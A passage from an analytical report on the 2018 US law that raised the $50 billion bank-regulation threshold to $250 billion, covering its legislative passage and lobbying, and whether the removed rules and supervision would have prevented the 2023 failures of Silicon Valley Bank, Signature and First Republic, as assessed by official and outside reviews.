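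The examples support his point about size better than they support a particular threshold for section 165. Countrywide was a thrift holding company and GMAC owned an industrial bank, so a rule for bank holding companies would have missed both, whatever the threshold. Bank of America had also just bought Merrill Lynch, and the figures don't show how much of its aid was due to Countrywide. National City is the clearest example because it was a bank holding company focused on traditional lending.

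Wilmarth also doubted that the Federal Reserve would use its discretion over banks below $250 billion. He thought the court decision that freed MetLife from designation would put pressure on the Federal Reserve to justify each action with a detailed cost-benefit analysis, and he did not expect it to commit the staff. He was partly wrong, since the Federal Reserve used the power in 2019 through a general rule, which avoided a separate dispute with each bank. Money and Banking's *Size is Overrated*, a blog post from March 2018, proposed applying the stricter rules to each midsized bank unless it could show that it was safe. This would reward banks for reducing their risk and make lawsuits less likely.

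In its March 2018 cost estimate, the Congressional Budget Office also judged that the bill would slightly increase the probability of a systemically important institution failing or of a financial crisis. It considered that probability small in any year under existing law. A small increase can still matter, because the losses in a crisis are so large. But the estimate covered the whole bill, so it does not isolate the effect of the new threshold.

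### From the CHOICE Act to the Senate bill

After the 2016 election, Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. On June 8, 2017, the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act, which would have loosened rules across the entire financial system, without any Democratic votes. In the Senate, Republicans held only 52 seats and needed 60 votes to end debate, so they could not pass such a bill without Democrats.

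Crapo, by then chairman of the banking committee, negotiated a narrower bill with a group of moderate Democrats that included Warner, Heidi Heitkamp, Joe Donnelly and Jon Tester. The senators announced their agreement on November 13, 2017. Sherrod Brown announced his opposition the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018). Brown had told the 2015 hearing that regulatory relief needed a broad bipartisan consensus. He opposed the bill even though his state, Ohio, was home to three large regional banks, so local banking interests do not predict every senator's position.

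Most of the bill had nothing to do with banks above $50 billion. Its provisions for smaller banks included:

- an exemption from the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit, for banks below $10 billion;
- a simpler capital test for banks below $10 billion;
- shorter regulatory reports for banks below $5 billion;
- less frequent examinations for banks up to $3 billion, instead of $1 billion.

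Other titles eased mortgage rules and gave consumers and veterans new credit protections, such as the right to freeze their credit reports.

Relief for community banks had support well outside the banking lobby. Tarullo had suggested exempting banks below $10 billion from the Volcker Rule in 2014, and Frank said in 2016 that Congress had not expected the rule to affect them. In 2014, community banks made up 98% of insured commercial banks but held just under 20% of commercial banking assets. Almost every senator represented some of them, and helping them carried little risk to the financial system. A senator could therefore present a vote for the bill as help for local lenders, even though it also gave relief to much larger banks.

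The Senate passed the bill on March 14, 2018, by 67 votes to 31. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 54* breaks down the vote by party. The House took up the Senate's text on May 22 (Congressional Record, 2018) and passed it the same day by 258 to 159.

| Chamber | Republicans (yes–no) | Democrats (yes–no) | Independents (yes–no) | Total (yes–no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 50–0 | 16–30 | 1–1 | 67–31 |
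| House | 225–1 | 33–158 | None | 258–159 |

About a third of the Senate Democrats who voted supported the bill, compared with about a sixth of House Democrats. The bill had seven more votes than the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. But senators voted on the whole package, so we can't tell from the count how many would have supported the $250 billion threshold on its own. In an interview for *When should a bank be considered “too big to fail”?* (Nguyen, 2023), for example, Columbia University law professor Kathryn Judge supported parts of the law that helped community banks but wanted a threshold below $250 billion. The community-bank provisions probably made the bill easier for Democrats to support, but nobody knows whether the threshold would have failed without them.

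### Did contributions change votes?

Opponents blamed money for the bill's support. Common Dreams' *24 Million Reasons Dems Back America's Worst Banks* (2018), an opinion article published the day before the Senate vote, named Democrats who had helped the bill advance and tied their support to lobbying and bank contributions. Such a list shows that donors gave to senators who voted their way, but not that the contributions changed any votes, because donors also give to politicians who already agree with them.

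Senators also had reasons besides donations for their votes. Heitkamp, Donnelly and Tester were all up for reelection in 2018 in states that Trump had won easily, where a bipartisan bill for local banks would have been attractive. Warner had asked about the costs of the $50 billion threshold at the 2015 hearing, before Becker's fundraiser, so Becker may have been supporting an existing ally.

Research on other bills has linked donations to votes in Congress. Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen's *Fifty Shades of Green* (2017) assembled broader data on political spending and reported direct links between contributions to individual members and important floor votes. It came out before the Senate introduced its bill. *Interest Groups in the US Influence Voting Behaviour on Contested Bills*, a summary from the German research institute ZEW, describes a study of House votes from 1990 to 2014 that narrowly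 passed or failed. In election years, interest groups donated more around the dates of these votes. That timing suggests that groups give with particular votes in mind, but the finding may not apply to the 2018 Act, which did not pass narrowly.

A better test is to follow the same legislator over several votes and check whether changes in contributions go with changes in position. This controls for anything that stays constant, such as general ideology. Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian's *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the US House of Representatives* cites a 2002 study by Thomas Stratmann that applied this method to financial services legislation. Applying it to the 2018 Act would require earlier votes on similar bank rules, and even then a legislator's views could have changed for reasons unrelated to money.

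Votes alone could also miss much of lobbying's effect. Regional banks spent years supplying testimony, letters and arguments before any senator voted on the bill. That work can put a problem on the agenda and shape the available solutions without changing any floor votes. Judge called lobbying one driving force behind the higher threshold, and described regional banks telling their members of Congress that they did not pose the same threat as the largest banks.

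### $50 billion was too low, but was $250 billion right?

Supporters of the bill often went from arguing that $50 billion was too low to arguing that $250 billion was right, but the evidence for each claim is different. The main proposals from critics of the old threshold differed widely.

| Source of proposal | Proposed threshold | Treatment of a $150 billion bank |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Policy Center, April 2014 | $250 billion, as a presumption | No enhanced standards unless the Council designated it |
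| Tarullo, May 2014 | $100 billion, "perhaps" | Supervisory stress tests and basic section 165 standards |
| Becker, March 2015 | $250 billion | No automatic enhanced standards |
| American Bankers Association, May 2015 | Tailoring instead of a fixed threshold | Depends on its business model and risk |
| Frank, November 2016 | $125 billion | Enhanced standards apply |
| Wilmarth, after the committee vote | $100 billion | Enhanced standards apply |
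| The 2018 Act | $250 billion, with discretion from $100 billion | Stress test and risk committee; other standards only if the Federal Reserve acts |

Tarullo, who enforced the rules, and Wilmarth, who wanted strict regulation of large banks, both favored a $100 billion threshold, so lobbying isn't needed to explain the belief that $50 billion was too low. Olson told the 2015 hearing that his task force had found no one who advocated keeping $50 billion, although Johnson and Warren defended it at the same hearing.

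The case for $250 billion was weaker. Olson said the task force had tried to calculate a number that would isolate the largest institutions, and that it would consider a better one if regulators had real flexibility. The figure was also convenient because the capital and liquidity rules already used it as a threshold. But those rules were added on top of the basic standards, so the fact that they started at $250 billion was not evidence that the basic standards should too. Economic growth doesn't justify the figure either. US nominal GDP grew by a little over a third between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold indexed to it would have been just under $70 billion.

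Lobbying is a more plausible explanation for the gap between $100 billion and $250 billion, because 21 of the 26 institutions that stood to gain from the higher threshold were in that range. Regions, at $120 billion, would have gained nothing from Tarullo's $100 billion threshold. SVB had only just passed $50 billion when the Act became law, so either threshold could have exempted it for a few years. But it had reached $220 billion by early 2022, according to Fortune (2023), and by then only the $250 billion threshold could still exempt it.

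This is evidence of motive, and the timing fits, but it doesn't prove that lobbying produced the $250 billion threshold. A think tank had proposed that figure eleven months before Becker did, and the largest trade group wanted a different system. The banks' campaign probably did less to set the figure than to turn a widely shared complaint about the $50 billion threshold into a bill and to keep $100 billion from becoming the compromise.

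## Which rules would have bound the banks that failed in 2023?

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed within eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Each had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, the range in which the 2018 Act had removed most automatic duties. Only SVB had a holding company, so most of section 165 would not have applied to the other two at any asset threshold. The older rules would have required SVB to hold more liquid assets, report lower capital and take stress tests sooner. None of these rules was strict enough to stop the run on SVB, but some would have applied years earlier, when the bank still had time to change course.

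### The three failures

All three banks relied heavily on deposits above the $250,000 limit on Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) coverage. Uninsured depositors can lose money when a bank fails, so they have a reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

SVB served technology and life-science companies and the venture capital funds behind them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-dated securities, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

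Signature financed commercial property and private equity funds and had taken large deposits from cryptocurrency firms. At one point, about 60 clients with more than $250 million each held about 40% of its deposits. The FDIC (2023) blamed the failure on a lack of cash after the closure of SVB and the winding-up of Silvergate, another bank with many crypto clients. It identified poor management as the root cause. Signature had hoped to borrow from the Federal Reserve against its loans to investment funds, but the New York Fed would not accept those loans as collateral.

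First Republic made large mortgages to wealthy households, many of them at low rates fixed for decades. Its run was slower. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there on March 16 to steady it, but withdrawals resumed after April 24, when the bank disclosed how much it had lost in deposits. The FDIC and California's regulator downgraded it four days later, which cut off most of its remaining ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve.

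| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | March 10 | March 12 | May 1 |
| Total assets | $212 billion at failure | $110 billion at the end of 2022 | $213 billion at the end of 2022 |
| Uninsured share of deposits | 94% | 90% | 68% |
| Losses at market prices | More than its capital | Not among the main causes that the FDIC identified | $5.2 billion on securities and $22.2 billion on loans |
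| Speed of the run | Over $40 billion on March 9, with $100 billion more expected on March 10 | Requests for 20% of deposits on March 10 | $25 billion on March 10, $40 billion on March 13 and $96 billion by March 24 |
| Estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund | About $20 billion | $2.5 billion | $13 billion at failure, then $15.6 billion |

The figures for SVB's uninsured deposit share and securities losses come from a review by the consulting firm Starling, which The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported on in September 2026. The FDIC gave the $20 billion estimate when it announced SVB's sale to First Citizens Bank in late March 2023. The FDIC's inspector general (FDIC OIG, 2023) recorded a slightly lower estimate for Signature, $2.4 billion, in April.

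### How rising interest rates cause losses

A 10-year Treasury note that pays 1% a year is worth $100 when the market interest rate is also 1%. If the rate rises to 4%, investors can buy new notes that pay four times as much, so they will pay only about $75.50 for the old one. The $75.50 figure comes from *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (Russo 2023), a report by the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

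Suppose a bank owns $100 of these notes and has financed them with $92 of deposits and $8 of capital. If its depositors stay for ten years, the government repays the full $100 and the bank never takes the $24.50 loss, though it may have to pay more interest to keep the deposits. If depositors withdraw an amount W, the bank has to sell notes at the lower price to pay them:

realized loss = W × (100 − 75.5) / 75.5 ≈ 0.32 × W

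A withdrawal of $10 costs the bank about $3.20 of its capital. A withdrawal of $25 costs it $8.10, more than all its capital. The bank then owes the remaining depositors $67, but its remaining notes would sell for only $50.50. Only the first depositors to leave are sure to get all their money back, so an uninsured depositor who understands this should leave early.

Accounting rules can keep such losses out of a bank's reported capital. A bank reports securities labeled "available for sale" at market value, but it reports those labeled "held to maturity" at roughly what it paid for them, and it treats most loans similarly. The market value of First Republic's loans appeared only in the notes to its accounts. At the end of 2022, SVB had $2.5 billion of unrealized losses on available-for-sale securities. Its total unrealized losses exceeded its capital of more than $10 billion, so most of them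 must have been on held-to-maturity securities.

### Two banks without a holding company

Neither Signature nor First Republic had a holding company. Signature was therefore not subject to most enhanced prudential standards (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The same reasoning applies to First Republic, although it was twice as large. Those standards would not have applied to either bank whether the threshold was $50 billion, $100 billion or $250 billion.

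One part of section 165, the requirement for company-run stress tests, does cover banks without a parent company. The 2018 Act exempted Signature and First Republic from this requirement by raising its threshold to $250 billion, but the banks would have designed and run the tests largely by themselves. Signature's record gives little reason to think the tests would have helped much. FDIC examiners criticized its liquidity stress testing every year from 2019 to 2022, and the bank never fixed the problem.

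Other rules applied to both banks without a holding company:

- the ordinary minimum capital requirements;
- continuous examination by dedicated FDIC teams, jointly with state regulators;
- ratings for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, which could lead to formal enforcement;
- the FDIC's own rule on resolution plans, which covers large insured banks and which the 2018 Act left alone.

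The capital requirements did not force either bank to change course. FDIC OIG (2023) found that First Republic counted as well capitalized at every examination, and suggested that regulators might need triggers not based on capital, because a bank can meet the capital minimums while its funding and interest rate risks get worse. No capital rule required First Republic to act on its own model's December 2022 projection that a further rise of two percentage points in interest rates would cut the economic value of its equity by 117%, to below zero.

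The liquidity coverage ratio was also separate from section 165, but neither bank had enough assets to come under the full version by size alone.

The old threshold could still have helped First Republic and Signature indirectly, by making SVB safer. First Republic gained deposits on March 9, the day of the run on SVB, and lost $25 billion the next day, when SVB closed. It might have avoided a run in March if SVB had survived, although rising interest rates would still have reduced its income. The case is weaker for Signature, which had its own problems with crypto clients and with Silvergate.

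### What SVB would have faced without the changes

The Federal Reserve took SVB's reported figures and applied the rules that would have been in force without the 2018 Act and the 2019 rules. This calculation can show whether SVB's actual balance sheet would have met the old requirements, but SVB might have had a different balance sheet if those requirements had applied. It might have held more cash and shorter bonds, or limited its size and foreign business to stay under the thresholds. The Federal Reserve acknowledged both possibilities.

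| Rule | Without the 2018 and 2019 changes | Rules actually in force |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full ratio, after foreign exposure passed $10 billion in mid-2020 | None yet; the 70% version was due in late 2023 |
| Losses on available-for-sale securities | Deducted from capital from 2021 | SVB could opt out |
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year from 2020 | Every two years from 2024 |
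| Company-run stress tests | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
| Capital plan | First due in April 2019 | First due in April 2022 |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
| Living will for the holding company | First due in July 2019 | None |

The first two rows depend on SVB's foreign exposure and have little to do with the $50 billion threshold. Regulators had set the $10 billion foreign-exposure test themselves, and they dropped it in 2019. If they had kept it, SVB would have come under the full liquidity ratio and the stricter capital rule even with the statutory threshold at $250 billion. Only the lighter version of the liquidity ratio applied to every bank above $50 billion, not the full ratio, as Russo writes. The other five rows depend more directly on the $50 billion threshold, though the Federal Reserve could have kept most of those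 duties for banks above $100 billion.

SVB would have comfortably met some of the old rules. The Federal Reserve estimated that it would have satisfied the 3% supplementary leverage ratio. It would also have met the net stable funding ratio (a one-year counterpart to the liquidity coverage ratio), which regulators had proposed but not yet adopted in 2018.

### The liquidity coverage ratio

SVB's ratio would have been below the required 100% in every month that the Federal Reserve checked, from March 2022 to February 2023. It would have started at 99.3% and fallen to a low of 73.2% in September. In December it would have been 90.8%, about $8 billion short. At the end of February, less than two weeks before the run, it would have been 82.6%, about $14 billion short. The bank would probably have needed more than these amounts, because banks usually keep a margin above the minimum.

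SVB would have met the lighter version of the liquidity requirement, which cuts assumed outflows to 70% of those in the full version, throughout the same 12 months. The old $50 billion threshold alone would therefore not have exposed a shortfall. SVB would have failed the full version, which would have applied to it only because of the foreign-exposure test.

Analysts who worked from public accounts reached different figures for the end of 2022. The Yale Program on Financial Stability estimated a ratio of 75%, $18 billion short of the requirement, according to Finadium, a financial research firm. Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, estimated either 101% or 75%, as Russo reports. Nelson's two figures differ because they use different amounts for the 30-day deposit outflow that SVB would have had to cover under the rule. With about $53 billion of liquid assets,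 SVB would have passed if that outflow was $52 billion and clearly failed if it was $70 billion. The Federal Reserve's estimates deserve more weight because it had SVB's detailed monthly liquidity reports.

Compliance would probably not have saved SVB once the run began. The bank faced about $142 billion of withdrawals over two days, and closing the February shortfall would have added only a tenth of that. Russo divides the $142 billion by Yale's estimate of a $71 billion expected outflow and calculates that SVB would have needed a ratio of 200%, twice the full requirement. Econbrowser's *SVB, SIFIs, Dodd-Frank, EGRRCPA, HQLA and the LCR* reports that Pat Toomey, a former senator who cosponsored the 2018 Act, has argued that the ratio would not have caught the problem. Stanford finance professor Darrell Duffie, who favors reforming liquidity rules, points out that SVB and Signature each lost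 more deposits in one day than the rule's assumed outflow for a month.

Russo also tries to estimate how much compliance would have reduced the risk of SVB running out of liquid assets. The model draws quarterly deposit growth from a normal distribution. In a stressed quarter, with zero average growth and four times the usual variance, SVB has a 0.7% chance of running out. Meeting the full ratio lowers that by 0.6 percentage points, which is most of the risk in the model, though Russo presents the change as tiny. More importantly, the model gives a collapse like the one in March 2023 a probability of practically zero. It estimates ordinary fluctuations in deposits and has no mechanism for a run, in which each withdrawal makes the next one more likely.

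The stronger argument for the liquidity ratio is that it could have prompted action in the year before the run. SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter, and a result below 100% would have put pressure on managers and supervisors while the bank still had time to raise capital or shorten the maturity of its bond portfolio. The rule would also have required SVB to test whether it could turn its liquid assets into cash. The bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022. However, publishing a shortfall could have frightened uninsured depositors months earlier.

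SVB responded poorly to the liquidity rule that did apply to it. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed the internal liquidity stress test required of Category IV companies. Managers planned to increase the bank's borrowing capacity but had not finished by March 2023, and they switched to less conservative assumptions that made the results look better. Monthly tests would have revealed the same shortfall more often. Another binding ratio might have been harder to adjust, because regulators set its assumptions, but supervisors would still have had to enforce it.

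Tarullo, Jeremy Stein (another former Federal Reserve governor) and several co-authors nevertheless concluded that liquidity rules were the key to preventing similar runs. According to American Banker's *Former Fed officials*, they wanted the full ratio to start at a lower asset threshold and also proposed new liquidity requirements. These proposals are compatible with the view that the old ratio alone would have been too weak.

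### Securities losses in capital

Deducting the losses on available-for-sale securities would have reduced SVB's main measure of capital by $1.9 billion at the end of 2022. Its ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets would have fallen from 12.1% to 10.4%. That would still have been well above the 7% needed to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, which consisted of a 4.5% minimum and a 2.5% buffer.

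This rule would therefore probably not have changed the outcome. It left out the much larger losses on securities held to maturity, and it would have given SVB a reason to put more of its bonds in that category. The Federal Reserve suggests that lower reported capital might have led the bank to raise money or make other business decisions. That is possible, especially since the losses began to build in early 2022, but with a 10.4% ratio SVB would have been under no legal pressure to do either.

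A rule that counted every unrealized loss would have been far more powerful, because it would have shown that SVB had no capital left at market prices. Duffie considers insufficient capital the cause of the failures. The old rules did not count all unrealized losses, so the finding supports a new capital rule more than it supports the one regulators removed.

The economist Paul Kupiec (2023), by contrast, told the Senate Banking Committee that the 2018 Act "had nothing to do with" SVB's failure, because the bank's public regulatory filings already showed that it was probably insolvent at market prices and vulnerable to a run. This is good evidence that supervisors didn't lack information, but it doesn't settle whether binding requirements would have made the bank act on it, which is the main purpose of a liquidity or capital rule.

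### Stress tests

Under the old rules, the Federal Reserve would have stress-tested SVB in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The tests would have revealed the bank's main weakness only if their scenarios included a sharp rise in interest rates. According to Mises Wire, a publication of the libertarian Mises Institute, the severe recession scenario that the Fed used to judge banks in 2022 did not include one. Rates rose in that year's baseline forecast, but the Fed did not judge banks on that forecast.

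Mises Wire also argues that SVB would easily have passed the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test. It reports that the 33 banks tested that year started with an average tier 1 capital ratio of 14.1% (a broader measure than common equity), which fell to 11.4% in the test scenario. SVB's ratio was 14.9%, and the bank held relatively few loans, which usually lose the most in a recession. Nobody ran the test on SVB, and Mises Wire opposes this kind of regulation, but the inference is reasonable. The annual tests would probably not have prevented the failure, and a good result might have reassured depositors and supervisors who had reason to worry.

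Company-run tests had more potential because SVB would have had to design scenarios around its own weaknesses. The Federal Reserve thinks this might have helped SVB identify its specific risks. But SVB's own models had already revealed such risks. It had breached its internal limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay, and over the same period it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Its managers would probably have found a way around the results of company-run tests too.

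### Earlier large-bank supervision

SVB grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021 without facing heightened standards, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Its holding company joined the Federal Reserve's large-bank portfolio only in February 2021, after passing $100 billion. Before that, about eight people supervised it, using measures meant for smaller banks. One of these, which compared "core" deposits with total assets, made SVB's funding look stable because it counted large uninsured balances as core deposits.

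The large-bank team that took over SVB's supervision at the Federal Reserve had about 20 people. It issued six findings about liquidity management in November 2021. In August 2022, 18 months after SVB moved to that team, the Federal Reserve downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017. If the move had happened in early 2019, when the old rules would have required a first capital plan, the same process could have led to a downgrade in the second half of 2020. SVB would then have faced closer supervision before most of its growth and well before interest rates began to rise in March 2022.

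Of the missing requirements, this one was the most likely to have changed the outcome. SVB could have bought shorter bonds with the deposits that arrived in 2020 and 2021, which would have been much cheaper than selling long ones after their price had fallen. But the estimate depends on supervisors finding the same problems in a smaller bank and pressing it to fix them. In reality, SVB still had 31 unresolved supervisory findings seven months after the downgrade. The Federal Reserve concluded that higher supervisory and regulatory requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made SVB more resilient.

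The record at the other two banks is another reason for caution about how much a specialist team would have achieved. Dedicated FDIC teams examined Signature and First Republic continuously for years before the banks failed. The agency had trouble filling the Signature team, and its examiners spent 11% fewer hours on First Republic over four years in which the bank doubled in size. In their report for 2021, examiners raised First Republic's liquidity rating to the highest grade, when three-quarters of its deposits were uninsured.

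## Do the official reviews blame the 2018 law?

The Federal Reserve's review, published seven weeks after SVB failed, found that the 2018 Act and the way the Fed carried it out had weakened oversight of the bank. The Fed's inspector general partly agreed. In September 2026 the consulting firm Starling, which Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman had hired, initially found that the 2018 changes did not cause examiners to act late. These conclusions conflict less than the political dispute over them suggests, because Starling's finding is about the examiners' delay, while the two earlier reviews also looked at how the changes had altered the rules and the supervision program.

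### The Barr review

Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, led the first review. Federal Reserve staff wrote it between March 13 and April 28, 2023, using the agency's confidential supervisory records, and published more than two dozen of those records with it. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the staff had the benefit of hindsight and that a longer review might reach different conclusions.

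The Federal Reserve (2023) announced four takeaways:

- SVB's board and managers failed to manage its risks.
- Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable SVB was as it grew.
- When supervisors did find problems, they did not make SVB fix them quickly enough.
- The Federal Reserve's tailoring of its rules after the 2018 Act, along with a shift in supervisory policy, "impeded effective supervision".

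Barr blamed the bank's managers first, calling the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in the cover letter that the Federal Reserve (2023) released with the review.

The fourth takeaway is about both rules and attitudes. The claim about rules is easy to verify because SVB faced lower requirements, but Barr's team conceded that stricter ones might not have prevented the failure.

The claim about attitudes is that examiners became less assertive. The Federal Reserve says that supervisory policy in these years put more weight on reducing the burden on banks, raised the burden of proof on supervisors and stressed due process for the firms they examined. It says that in some cases this made staff slower to act and reluctant to escalate problems. Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision until October 2021, had set out to change the agency's culture. In 2018 he predicted that this would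 be "the most consequential thing I do", according to a June 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

This second claim is harder to prove. Bankregblog, a blogger on bank regulation, wrote in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that the review's conclusions about diminished supervisors were its most interesting but also its "most nebulous". The Federal Reserve itself described the root cause of the delays as "difficult to ascertain" and suggested unclear authority was partly responsible. Examiners in San Francisco had the power to change SVB's ratings, but in practice they sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. The two offices spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

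The review does connect the rules to the delay at one point. The regulations gave SVB a long transition period after it passed $100 billion, so the enhanced prudential standards did not apply to it until July 2022. Supervisors did not want to appear to be imposing those standards early, "in light of policymaker directives". The new examination team also received a six-month waiver before it had to issue its first ratings.

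### What the inspector general found

Federal law required the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). An inspector general must investigate whenever a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, and by May 2023 the FDIC had lowered its estimate for SVB to about $16.1 billion. The review covers supervision from January 2018 to March 2023, and its evidence includes examination reports, internal records of meetings about ratings, staffing data and interviews with officials.

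The inspector general agreed with Barr that SVB's managers were mainly at fault. The inspector general also found that examiners did not adapt as SVB grew, that the Federal Reserve handled the bank's move to the large-bank team badly, and that this team paid too little attention to the effect of rising interest rates.

The 2018 Act is relevant to the first finding. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for supervision by its large-bank examiners from $50 billion to $100 billion. SVB had just over $50 billion in assets at the start of that year, so the change kept it with the regional-bank examiners until 2021. Those examiners were expected to treat all banks between $10 billion and $100 billion in much the same way. One Board official told the inspector general that supervision of the larger banks in that range became more "small bank like". Another said the Board had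 taken the Act as a message to reduce the burden of supervision as well as regulation.

The effects are visible in the examiners' schedule. A computer model recommended how many hours to spend on each bank, and officials said the Federal Reserve had developed it for banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours the model recommended | 4,870 | 3,920 | Not given |
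| Of which for liquidity | 50 | 50 | Not given |
| Hours examiners spent | 7,919 | 6,872 | 24,719 |
| Team in charge | Regional-bank | Regional-bank | Large-bank |

The model assigned about 1% of its recommended hours to liquidity, although SVB's deposits were concentrated and potentially volatile. One employee called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". Examiners exceeded the recommended total in both years, but their hours fell from 2019 to 2020 while SVB's assets rose from almost $70 billion to over $100 billion.

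The Act was only one of the inspector general's four reasons for this failure to adapt. The others were too few examiners and hours, too little experience with large banks, and a pause in on-site examinations during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pause led examiners to cancel five examinations of SVB. The Federal Reserve had classed SVB as low risk because the pandemic did less harm to technology firms than to hotels and restaurants.

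The second finding is that the higher threshold delayed SVB's move to the large-bank team. SVB's assets first passed $100 billion in December 2020, but the Federal Reserve did not start staffing a large-bank team until their four-quarter average passed that level in June 2021. (Barr's review dates the move itself to February 2021.) The team was not fully staffed until August 2022, by which time SVB had grown from about $161 billion to $211 billion. The inspector general attributed the poor handover to a lack of guidance and to the same worry Barr had described about seeming to apply the enhanced standards too soon.

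The third finding has little to do with the Act. The Federal Reserve's risk analysts began warning about rising interest rates in late 2020, and in June 2022 they put SVB's holding company on a watch list. The large-bank examiners still did not carry out a dedicated review of its interest rate risk before the bank failed in March 2023. They had scheduled one for that May. The inspector general thought they had concentrated on SVB's risk-management procedures and missed its worsening finances. This weakens the argument that an earlier move to the large-bank team would have saved SVB, because that team overlooked the most important losses.

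The inspector general's seven recommendations all concern training, planning, staffing and other supervisory practices, and none would change the threshold. This focus is to be expected because the review's legal purpose was to examine an agency's supervision, so it is little evidence of whether the inspector general thought $250 billion was the right figure.

### Two readings of the same report

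Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal told Bowman in the June 2026 letter that both official reviews had found the 2019 tailoring rule to be a "key contributing cause" of the failure. By contrast, the law firm Davis Polk, in a note to clients, read the inspector general as blaming the Act only for lighter supervision during the short period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and as not blaming Quarles at all.

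Warren's "key" overstates the Act's role in the inspector general's report, which lists it as one of four causes of one of three supervisory failures. But Davis Polk's reading is too narrow. The "short period" lasted from early 2018 to December 2020, almost three of the roughly five years under review. The inspector general found that worry about applying the enhanced standards too early also hampered the handover, which took place after SVB had passed $100 billion.

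Davis Polk is right that the inspector general did not repeat Barr's charge against Quarles. Quarles disputes the charge. He says he told examiners at a series of staff meetings to stop spending time on routine administrative matters and concentrate on dangers such as interest rate and liquidity risk. He argues that SVB's 31 open supervisory findings show they ignored him. Davis Polk notes that no transcript of these meetings is public, so nobody outside the agency can check whether his advice made examiners more focused or more timid.

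The law firm also cites a stronger argument against blaming the Act, from an October 2023 report by experts led by Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the 2008 crisis. They wrote that supervisors should not have needed enhanced standards to catch such basic mismanagement. The Act did not change examiners' power to act against unsafe practices at a bank of any size. The inspector general's evidence suggests that examiners made little use of this power at SVB because they had few hours, little experience with large banks and an expectation that regional banks should get lighter treatment. Only that expectation is clearly connected to the Act.

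The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its review of SVB and Signature in March 2024. Its title called for "More Timely Escalation of Supervisory Action". In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren wrote that two of the three government reviews explicitly identified deregulation as a contributing factor. She cited Barr's and the inspector general's, so even by her count the GAO's review did not.

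### Starling's initial findings

Bowman voted for the 2019 tailoring rule as a Federal Reserve governor, and had wanted an outside review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure since June 2023. When she confirmed in March 2026 that the Federal Reserve had hired an external firm, she already attributed the failure to supervision and bank management, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026).

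The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes its purpose as identifying "the shortcomings in our supervision" that kept the agency from acting promptly. That stated purpose doesn't include judging whether Congress or the Federal Reserve should have kept stricter rules for a bank of SVB's size.

Bowman announced the initial findings in London on September 18, 2026. According to the Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, Starling examined whether supervisors had identified SVB's weaknesses in advance, why they delayed, and whether their inaction contributed to the failure. The firm concluded that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022 and did not take "prompt and decisive action".

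Starling attributed the delay partly to a longstanding culture of risk aversion, in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right. Unclear authority over decisions made this worse. Bowman said that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles caused the delay. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, which carries a CNN report, adds that Quarles had left his post before the weaknesses became most apparent, and that the Federal Reserve had not yet released the full report.

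Bowman's summary offered little new evidence for these conclusions. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, an American Banker article, describes Starling's preliminary report as an assessment of the three earlier government reviews' conclusions. If so, Starling's denial is mainly a different judgment about a record others had already examined. Some new evidence came from another consulting firm, Charles River Associates, which analyzed social media. Barr's team had written that social media fueled the run, but the firm found that 96% of the online discussion of the run came after SVB's failure was inevitable.

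Bowman discussed the review again in testimony that the Federal Reserve published on November 30, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, she repeated that supervisory action had failed to address SVB's vulnerabilities, and the finding was already shaping a reorganization of the Fed's oversight. PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can’t Be Handled at Meetings Speed* adds that in April 2022, SVB's improved liquidity framework projected a $35 billion funding gap in a 30-day stress. If examiners saw that projection, it supports Starling's view that the warning signs were visible by the spring of 2022.

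### The dispute over Starling's independence

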